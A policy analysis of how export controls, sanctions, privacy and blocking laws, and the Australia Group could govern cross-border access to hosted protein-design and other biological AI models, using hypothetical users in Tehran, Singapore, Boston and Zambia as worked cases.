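Brockmann and colleagues doubt that a fully automated service counts as technical assistance, but they think the case is stronger if staff help a customer plan an experiment. The same distinction would probably apply to a design tool. A French company that only returns binding scores may not be giving technical assistance, but it may be if its scientists advise the customer on which variants to make.

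The regulation exempts basic scientific research. Brockmann and colleagues expect that an optimised DNA sequence from a cloud laboratory would usually count as an early research product and could qualify for the exemption. Many designs from biological models might qualify for the same reason, which would leave the regulation with little to control.

The AI Act, by contrast, applies under Article 2 to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are. It also applies to foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU. It does not restrict sending models out of Europe. A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU, though some open-source models are exempt. The European Commission can fine such a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,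 and can order it to withdraw a model.

The EU AI Act could cover a Jakarta company if a laboratory in Lyon uses its protein designs, but the company would have few duties under it. The Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Evo 2 does neither, so the computing power used to train it would not normally be enough to make it general-purpose. Protein design is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act excludes models and systems developed solely for scientific research. The Act matters more for a general AI agent that operates design tools, because the agent's developer may have duties concerning biological risk.

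### Deciding who is foreign

A rule for foreign users requires the provider to know which users are foreign. Providers commonly start with the user's location. Solicitors Journal (2026) reports that some publish lists of supported regions, which they can change during a contract.

A provider can easily check the internet address that comes with every query, but the address shows where the connection enters the provider's network, and a user can change that with a virtual private network (VPN) or a rented server. American policy weakens this check in Iran. The Treasury authorises companies to supply Iranians with VPN software so that they can escape censorship, and the same software hides their location from American model providers.

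Payment details are harder to fake, since a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity. But free accounts need no payment, and a university or reseller may pay for hundreds of people.

Checking nationality means examining a document from every user, which Anthropic could not do at short notice in June. A person's nationality can also depend on which law applies. The State Department's arms rules count citizenships a person used to hold, but the EAR's deemed export rule does not. A scientist who moved from China to Canada and became a citizen there could therefore be Chinese under the arms rules and Canadian under the deemed export rule.

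A company's place of incorporation is easy to find in a public register, but setting up a company in a convenient country costs little. The location of the ultimate parent's headquarters is a better test of who controls a company. But a provider may have to trace several layers of ownership to find it, and will still miss control through loans, contracts or a minority shareholding. A company can also move its headquarters. Neither test covers a person who opens an account as an individual.

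Four people might want to use a protein-design model on an American server: a student in Tehran, a chemist at the Singapore unit of a Chinese drug company, a French postdoctoral researcher in Boston, and a customer of a Turkish reseller.

| What the provider checks | Student in Tehran | Chemist in Singapore | French postdoc in Boston | Reseller's customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Iran, unless she uses a VPN | Singapore | United States | Wherever the reseller's server is |
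| Payment | Nothing, on a free account | Singapore | Her university's | The reseller's |
| Nationality | Iranian | Depends on the chemist | French | Unknown |
| Place of incorporation | Does not apply | Singapore | Her university is American | The reseller is Turkish |
| Headquarters of ultimate parent | Does not apply | China | Her university's is American | The reseller's is in Turkey |

*The provider checks the organisation behind the account where there is one.*

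### Four users

The student in Tehran is the clearest case, because an American provider may not offer a service to someone in Iran unless an authorisation applies. The closest authorisation covers online communication. According to guidance from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, OFAC (2024), it includes email, video calls, automated translation and e-learning platforms, but not business software such as payroll programs. A protein-design tool does not look like communication either. A student who works for a state university faces a further obstacle, because the authorisation mostly excludes the Iranian government.

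Until recently, another licence let American universities offer Iranians some online courses, including introductory science. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) suspended it indefinitely on 24 August, with a short period to wind down existing arrangements. The provider could apply for a licence, but since 10 September OFAC has refused Iran-related applications by default, with some exceptions, according to Mondaq's *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures* (2026). The student can still try to download Boltz-1 or get a copy from a friend in another country. The sanctions thus keep her from using the hosted service, where the provider could have seen her work, and leave her with a copy of the model that nobody can monitor.

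The chemist in Singapore is a harder case. Four of the checks in the table would not reveal the Chinese parent. The headquarters check would reveal it, but BIS has used that check for advanced chips and large data centres, and no American rule applies it to ordinary queries to a biological model. If neither company is on a restricted list, the provider can probably answer the chemist's queries without a licence.

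An answer that contains controlled biological technology would normally need a licence even if the company had no connection with China, because Singapore does not belong to the Australia Group. If the provider knows that the chemist will send the design to the parent company, it should treat China as a destination too. The ownership test therefore matters most when the output is not controlled. A government that wants to keep China from using a particular model at all will need a rule that restricts access itself.

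The French postdoc passes every geographical check, but she is a foreign person under the deemed export rule. Because France belongs to the Australia Group, she can receive most controlled biological technology under the EAR without a licence, but she needs authorisation to receive anything controlled under the State Department's arms rules. While she is in Boston, she is also a US person under section 744.6, so she may not support a foreign biological weapons programme. If she became a permanent resident, she would stop being a foreign person, even though her knowledge and intentions would not have changed.

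The June order would have excluded the postdoc because of her nationality, but her university would have had difficulty applying it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies might have to control internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a restricted model, as well as people's direct logins. If an American colleague set up an agent that designed proteins for the whole laboratory, the postdoc might use the model without having an account.

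For the last case, suppose that an Istanbul company builds the American model into its own software and sells it to 200 laboratories, one of them in Shiraz, Iran. The American provider sees queries from one Turkish customer. The Iran regulations prohibit the provider from supplying a service to a company in another country if it knows, or has reason to know, that the service is specifically for Iran. They also prohibit supplying a service that will become part of another service going exclusively or predominantly to Iran. The second prohibition would not cover a product with one Iranian customer in 200, but the first could well cover queries that the provider knew were for Shiraz.

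OFAC expects cloud companies in roughly this position to examine the information they have in the ordinary course of business. They need not investigate each user if their customers provide authorised communication services to Iranians, but they have to consider whether they are supporting a prohibited export if their customers provide payroll software. Protein design seems more like payroll software than a communication service.

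BIS's presumption of knowledge puts more pressure on companies that sell advanced chips to foreign data centres. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) suggests that companies may have to rewrite contracts along the whole chain to learn who the final customers are. No similar presumption applies to companies that sell access to biological models. These providers can forbid resale, as OpenAI does for its approved biology customers, or require resellers to identify their users. If a reseller only promises to obey export law, that clause helps the provider defend itself but does not reveal whether the reseller has users in Shiraz.

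The Turkish company is also at risk, because the sanctions prohibit foreigners from knowingly passing some American services on to Iran, and OFAC can act against companies in Turkey. On 4 September 2026, OFAC blocked a Turkish bank and two subsidiaries for helping Iran use international banking channels. Sanctions like these can worry the company's bank even without a Turkish court's approval.

### When the host is foreign

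In all four cases the model was on an American server. Suppose instead that a start-up in Jakarta hosts Boltz-1 alongside its own model, which designs viral variants for gene therapy. Anyone with an email address can use both. The company has no American staff, investors or offices.

The United States has little direct authority over this company. Boltz-1 is American, but its weights are public. Section 744.6 does not apply to Indonesians in Indonesia, and the home-grown model is not an American item. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule once included a provision that, according to National Law Review, could put weights trained anywhere in the world under the EAR if the computing facility relied on American AI chips. The provision covered only the very large closed models in ECCN 4E091, which would have excluded a gene-therapy model.

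BIS could write a new rule for biological models trained on American chips, using the same legal theory that the EAR already apply to foreign factory products. However, it would be difficult to prove that a small model came from such chips, and its developer could use older ones. The rule would probably influence a company that hoped to buy more American hardware, but it would have little effect on a university with a few GPUs it already owned.

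BIS might be able to influence the service through the chips that run it. Indonesia is one of five countries for which BIS recently added licence requirements for advanced chips, and BIS could attach conditions about biological models to new licences. But a single GPU can serve many biologists, so the company may never need another shipment. BIS could also enforce an older rule against using any item subject to the EAR to make biological weapons, if it could prove that someone knew of that use.

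Secondary sanctions could hurt the company more. If it sold to Iran's technology sector, the Treasury could threaten to cut it off from dollar payments, and its bank and card processor would probably drop it. A free service is less vulnerable to this threat. The Iran sanctions also provide no grounds for punishing a host that merely fails to check its users.

Indonesia's government has the real authority over the company, and can inspect it, require user checks and prosecute its owners. If Indonesia does not consider the service dangerous, other countries can ask it to act or try to put pressure on the company, but they cannot order the service to stop.

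*Solicitors Journal* compared the June 2026 order with the American attempt to limit exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once good encryption software was available around the world. It suggested that the AI models might be easier to control, for now, because customers reach them through an API and running them usually takes a data centre. Most closed biological models are also reached through an API, but they don't need a data centre. Neither condition applies to Boltz-1, which is much closer to encryption software.

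Strict American rules could also make foreign hosts more attractive. National Law Review reports that after the order against Anthropic, President Macron of France warned that sudden American cut-offs would damage both American AI companies and the economies that rely on them. A biologist in Paris who expects another cut-off has a reason to choose the Jakarta service, even if its safety checks are worse.

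### Why enforcement usually falls on the provider

A government can enforce access rules more easily against a provider than against users abroad. A provider can be identified, located and fined, and it usually wants to stay in business. It can also change its software for thousands of users at once. A user abroad may have given a false name, and American police cannot arrest people in other countries. Commerce therefore sent its June letter to Anthropic, which cut off the users.

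Governments sometimes pursue individuals. OFAC reached a $1,427,230 settlement with one person in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026). The U.S. government can pursue people more easily when they live in the United States, have property there or want to travel there.

Brockmann and colleagues point out that the people involved in a cloud laboratory can also be hard to punish. The machines record each step, which is good evidence of what happened. But many countries require proof of intent for a criminal conviction, and an automated process shows little about what anyone intended. Prosecutors would have the same problem with a design service. If officials warn the provider beforehand, they can more easily make a case against it, because it can't claim that it did not know its obligations.

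If the duty falls on providers, they will tend to refuse whole countries when the penalty for serving the wrong person is large and the penalty for refusing the right one is small. A student who wants to design a brewing enzyme is then likely to lose access along with anyone dangerous, while a front company may keep its account. The Treasury's August designations included a procurement network that it said used front companies to get sensitive technology for an Iranian defence university. A provider that checked only the company opening the account would have had little reason to suspect the real user.

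### Privacy and blocking laws

The checks that one country wants may break the law in another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so an American provider needs a legal ground for collecting a French scientist's passport details. A legal obligation is one such ground, but it must come from EU or member-state law, so an American order would not be enough by itself. The provider could argue that it had a legitimate interest in preventing misuse and that it collected no more data than it needed. That argument is good for a model trained on dangerous pathogen data but poor for one that predicts whether two harmless proteins will interact.

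The GDPR would also make it harder for BIS to get users' records from a French host. An order from a foreign agency does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad, so the host would need an international agreement or another basis that the GDPR accepts. Going through the French authorities might be safer for BIS, though slower.

Some laws forbid companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The EU adopted one in 1996 and extended it to American sanctions on Iran in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this law in 2021, in a case about Telekom Deutschland, which had cancelled telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank. The court held that a company can normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with the American sanctions, it has to prove that it had a different reason. A German company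 that closed an Iranian customer's account on a protein-design service could face the same argument. The conflict between EU law and American sanctions has probably narrowed since September 2025, when the EU restored many of its own sanctions on Iran.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue organisations that carry out foreign governments' discriminatory measures against them. A Singapore cloud company with customers in China could therefore face American penalties for serving a Chinese drug company or a Chinese lawsuit for refusing.

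A provider would have less trouble with blocking laws if it admitted people according to their institution, project and safety oversight, and applied the same criteria to every nationality. But an American provider would still have to refuse a student in Tehran, however good her project was.

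## Could several countries share access rules, and who would be left out?

If an American provider refuses a customer, the customer can try a host in another country, such as Indonesia. Governments faced the same problem with the chemicals and equipment used to make weapons, and since 1985 some of them have coordinated their export controls through the Australia Group. The group has no rules about hosted models, but it is the most likely place for countries to start sharing access rules, because its members already coordinate controls on dangerous biological items.

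### How the Australia Group works

The Australia Group is "not a treaty", according to *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020). It supports the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaties that ban those weapons, but operates independently of both. It began with 15 members, and India was the latest country to join, in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025). According to the World Trade Organization, an applicant should belong to both conventions, should make, export or tranship controlled items, and should be willing to penalise exporters who break the rules.

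Members agree by consensus on common lists of what to control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation divides the lists into five categories: ingredients for chemical weapons, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The equipment lists include related software, such as the DNA synthesiser software that members added in 2021.

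The lists have no legal force until each member puts them into its own law. BIS did this for decisions from four meetings held in 2023 and 2024. Its rule took effect on 23 December 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*, and among other changes it controlled machines that make peptides (short chains of amino acids).

Each government also makes its own licensing decisions. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government refuses to export a listed item if it judges that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion. It considers the buyer's record, any intermediaries and the receiving country's export controls. Before approving a sale, it should also be satisfied that the buyer will not re-export the item,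 that the receiving government would control a re-export, or that nobody will pass the item on without the exporting government's consent.

Members notify each other when they refuse an export licence. Suppose France refuses to let a company abroad buy a listed fermenter, and the company then orders a similar one from Germany. Germany has to consult France before it grants a licence, although it may still grant one. The group calls this its "no undercut policy". It does not apply to refusals under catch-all rules, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item that may be meant for a weapon.

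### What could carry over to access control

Member countries could agree on common criteria for access to hosted models, leave each decision to national authorities, and tell each other about refusals. It would be hard to decide what the criteria and refusal notices would refer to.

The guidelines cover "tangible and intangible transfers" to places outside a government's jurisdiction, which includes emailing model weights abroad. Answering a query on a domestic server does not move the model, so members would have to extend the guidelines to cover use as well as transfer, or apply them only to answers that contain controlled technology.

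Members would also have to decide what to list. A list of named models would go out of date quickly. Decisions from the group's 2023 meeting in Rome took at least a year to reach American law, and newer models could overtake the listed ones in that time. Members could instead list capabilities, such as predicting which mutations help a pandemic virus evade immunity. That list would last longer, but developers would have to test their models to find out which ones it covered.

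Notices of refusal work when two governments can tell that they have received the same order. The guidelines treat two exports as essentially identical if they involve the same agent, or equipment of similar specifications, going to the same recipient. It is harder to judge whether two protein-design models are similar, and a user can open an account elsewhere under another name. Hardly any biological models are on a control list, so a government that refused to export one would also normally do so under a catch-all rule, and the no-undercut policy would not apply. Members are only encouraged to exchange information about such refusals.

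BIS expected few licence applications from its control on synthesiser software, but a popular hosted service may consider thousands of accounts, and the company running it decides most of them without telling any government. Members might therefore want notices only when a provider suspected a weapons purpose, not when a student lacked an institutional email address.

The Australia Group does not seem to have started on any of this. After its June 2026 plenary in Paris, it reported that members had discussed artificial intelligence and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026), the same words it had used a year earlier (Australia Group, 2025). Its technical experts discussed controls on intangible transfers at both meetings, but the public statements don't mention hosted software.

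### What cloud laboratories show

The closest precedent is the study of cloud laboratories by Brockmann and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Customers of these laboratories design an experiment online, follow the data almost live and adjust the instructions while the robots work. Some mail in samples or have products sent back.

The researchers checked each of these steps to see where an export licence might be necessary. Export controls applied fairly clearly to the physical shipments. A customer who sends a listed pathogen to a laboratory in another country may need a licence, as may a laboratory that ships a listed product back. It was much less clear whether the controls applied to the digital steps, and a hosted design model has only digital steps.

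| What may cross the border | Cloud laboratory | Hosted design model |
|---|---|---|
| Samples sent in | Licence needed if listed | None |
| Instructions | Could be controlled technology, but unlikely | Seldom controlled, unless they contain unpublished data on a listed agent |
| Data or designs sent back | Controlled in some cases; often exempt as basic research | Much the same |
| Products sent back | Licence needed if listed | None |
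| The operator's software | Customers use it on the server; countries differ on whether this is an export | The same |

Catch-all rules might fill some of the gaps, but they depend on someone knowing that the purpose is weapons. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that a small start-up would notice a customer hiding such a purpose. There are few warning signs when the work involves a new agent instead of a listed one. Brockmann and colleagues also question how far a laboratory could verify a customer's address and affiliation, and expect such checks to hinder independent groups more than states.

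Cloud laboratories are in some ways easier to supervise than models, because there are few of them, mostly in the United States, Britain, China, Canada and Singapore, and they cannot be downloaded. Some American operators have reported that working with the authorities helped them vet customers better. There are far more biological models, and their developers are far more scattered, so officials could not get to know every developer.

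In modest recommendations for SIPRI, Brockmann and colleagues asked the Australia Group to have its licensing and enforcement experts discuss how controls apply to software that customers use as a service. They also asked it to have its technology experts consider whether to add list entries for AI-enabled analysis and experiment design. At the group's 2025 plenary, Brockmann presented options for improving its work. The recommendations also asked the EU to finish its guidelines on intangible transfers and include realistic examples from biotechnology. Agreement on whether hosted use is an export would be worthwhile, but it would not by itself settle whom providers should admit.

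### What a shared regime would need

Countries would first have to agree on how dangerous each kind of model is. Candidates for a shared scale include the Nuclear Threat Initiative's four risk levels and the Biosecurity Data Levels. Carter and Olsen report that CEPI, the vaccine funder, has begun working with RAND on misuse scenarios for its own platform, and they hope its practices will grow into global norms. Because the same few organisations advise on several of these schemes, their tiers might be fairly easy to reconcile. No government appears to have adopted any of the schemes.

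Mutual recognition would let a scientist who had passed checks in one country use models in another. If a Danish agency verified a virologist, an American provider would accept the result without examining her passport and grant documents itself. Governments would have to agree on what the checks included, who could withdraw an approval, and how to protect scientists' personal data.

The G7 countries have discussed something that looks similar. Days after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that leaders were considering a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The scheme was meant for cybersecurity, not biology. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the partners would use the models to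 strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Commerce later exempted some organisations, but this was an American decision about American models, and no country agreed to accept another's checks.

In October, the G7's digital ministers discussed the security of the most advanced AI models, and their chair's statement left open the option of setting up a high-level expert group, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Such a group might later take up biological tools.

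For sharing refusals, an industry group may be a better template than the Australia Group. Brockmann and colleagues describe the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which DNA synthesis companies formed in 2009. Its members follow a common protocol for screening orders and customers, and have up to 80% of the world's commercial capacity for gene-length DNA. A major cloud laboratory operator has also joined. Model hosts could form a similar consortium and add a confidential list of refused customers, which would be quicker than passing each case through two governments. But a few companies cannot account for 80% of biological models, and nobody seems to have begun such a list.

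The hardest part is writing a rule for hosts outside the group. Members could adapt the Australia Group's re-export requirements, letting a company move closed weights to a foreign data centre only if the host promised to apply the members' checks and not pass the weights on. This would give members some control over models whose weights have not yet left their countries, but not over Boltz-1 or a model that an outside country trained itself.

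Countries outside the Australia Group can also become "adherents" by telling its chair that they will follow the guidelines and lists without joining. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan ten years earlier, so adherence is spreading slowly. Many other countries use the lists without any formal declaration. Brockmann and colleagues also recommend working through Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. The resolution has the advantage of covering China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, none of which belongs to the group.

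### Scientists without a recognised institution

The Australia Group has no African members. Suppose a virologist at a provincial university in Zambia wants to know which variants of a local virus might escape existing antibodies. No member government has verified her, and an American provider may never have heard of her university. She could ask a collaborator in Germany to sponsor her, but then her access would depend on the collaborator's goodwill, possibly in the middle of an outbreak.

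CEPI has had to consider cases like hers because it intends its platform for use worldwide. In March 2026, it held a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Africa. Carter and Olsen report that participants wanted decisions about who counts as a trusted user to take account of local circumstances and follow the principle of equitable access, with representative and transparent bodies overseeing those decisions. African scientists would then probably help decide which African institutions qualify, a role that a club of exporting countries does not offer them.

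Defenders of managed access reply that the virologist could use a hosted model even if she had no suitable GPU. Carter and Butchello make equitable access one of their framework's two central principles and ask hosting platforms to expand access through easy-to-use APIs.

The reply is sound but incomplete. Hosting would help her if somebody paid for it and could vouch for her, and a group of wealthy governments could arrange both. If they agreed only on the checks, she would be worse off than a colleague in Denmark, and possibly worse off than she is now.

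### The duty to share science

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention commits its parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology, and gives them a right to take part in it. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Iran and some other developing countries have long argued that the Australia Group's controls breach Article X, because a group of mostly richer countries decides what the rest may buy.

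The group answers that it is carrying out Article III. Its guidelines state that they are not intended to impede trade or cooperation that "could not contribute" to weapons activities. This promise is narrow, since a great deal of ordinary biology could contribute to a weapon. Australia (2026) told the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty that the group's lists strike "the appropriate balance" between stopping proliferation and enabling legitimate use. The group's members also say they support a proposed mechanism for international cooperation under the biological weapons treaty, but in June 2026 they were still encouraging progress on it.

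Access rules would probably reopen this argument. A design from a hosted model is scientific information, so a government would find it hard to reconcile barring a whole country from harmless protein design with Article X. That article binds states, however, so a university or company that turns away an unknown user under its own terms has not obviously breached anything. Refused countries would have a stronger complaint if governments wrote common terms and required providers to follow them. Governments could weaken that complaint by assessing projects instead of nationalities, restricting only the most dangerous models, and giving reasons for refusals.

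### How other governments reacted in June

The order against Anthropic made many governments doubt that they could rely on American models. President Macron of France, who hosted the G7 summit that month, said it was a "good thing" that the United States recognised the dangers of advanced AI but called its response "strictly nationalist" (AP, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, 2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

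Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, spoke of reducing dependence on a small number of providers, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was milder, praising American efforts to make companies act responsibly and saying it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models.

Some of Europe's plans for home-grown AI came before the order. The Commission had already published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which, according to Solicitors Journal, would support research, expand data centres and steer public purchasing towards European cloud companies. It had also announced "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for AI. The order gave supporters of these plans a vivid example, but it did not make the plans easier to carry out. National Law Review reports that the United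 States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and that many national projects build on American or Chinese open models.

Biological models are cheap enough to train that a government worried about being cut off could pay for its own. A European protein model would probably fall under the same shared rules as an American one. The greater risk is that a strict club would lead countries outside it to pay for their own models and hosts, and those hosts would have no reason to follow the club's rules.

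American officials have since emphasised availability. In Gulf News' *US sees India as 'extraordinary' AI partner, says Howard Lutnick*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says that the United States wants to offer its best models to "all of our partners, friends, and allies". The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, published on 9 November 2026, aims for advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Neither statement commits anyone to keep a particular service running.

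### Is refusing use milder than refusing the model?

Supporters of access control can say that it takes less away from the people it affects than export control does. A provider can reopen an account after an appeal, or disable only a model's most dangerous function. The Zambian virologist might be able to query a model whose weights no government would let her download. Under export control, she gets no use of the model if a member state refuses her a licence for the weights.

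Hosted access is also easier to take away later. The June order cut off Anthropic's customers, but a laboratory with weights on its own machine would have carried on working. Scientists who expect to be cut off will prefer a worse model that they can keep. A shared regime could partly ease this worry by promising notice before any general cut-off and time to finish work under way, much as BIS's November chip rule gave existing data centres time to get a licence.
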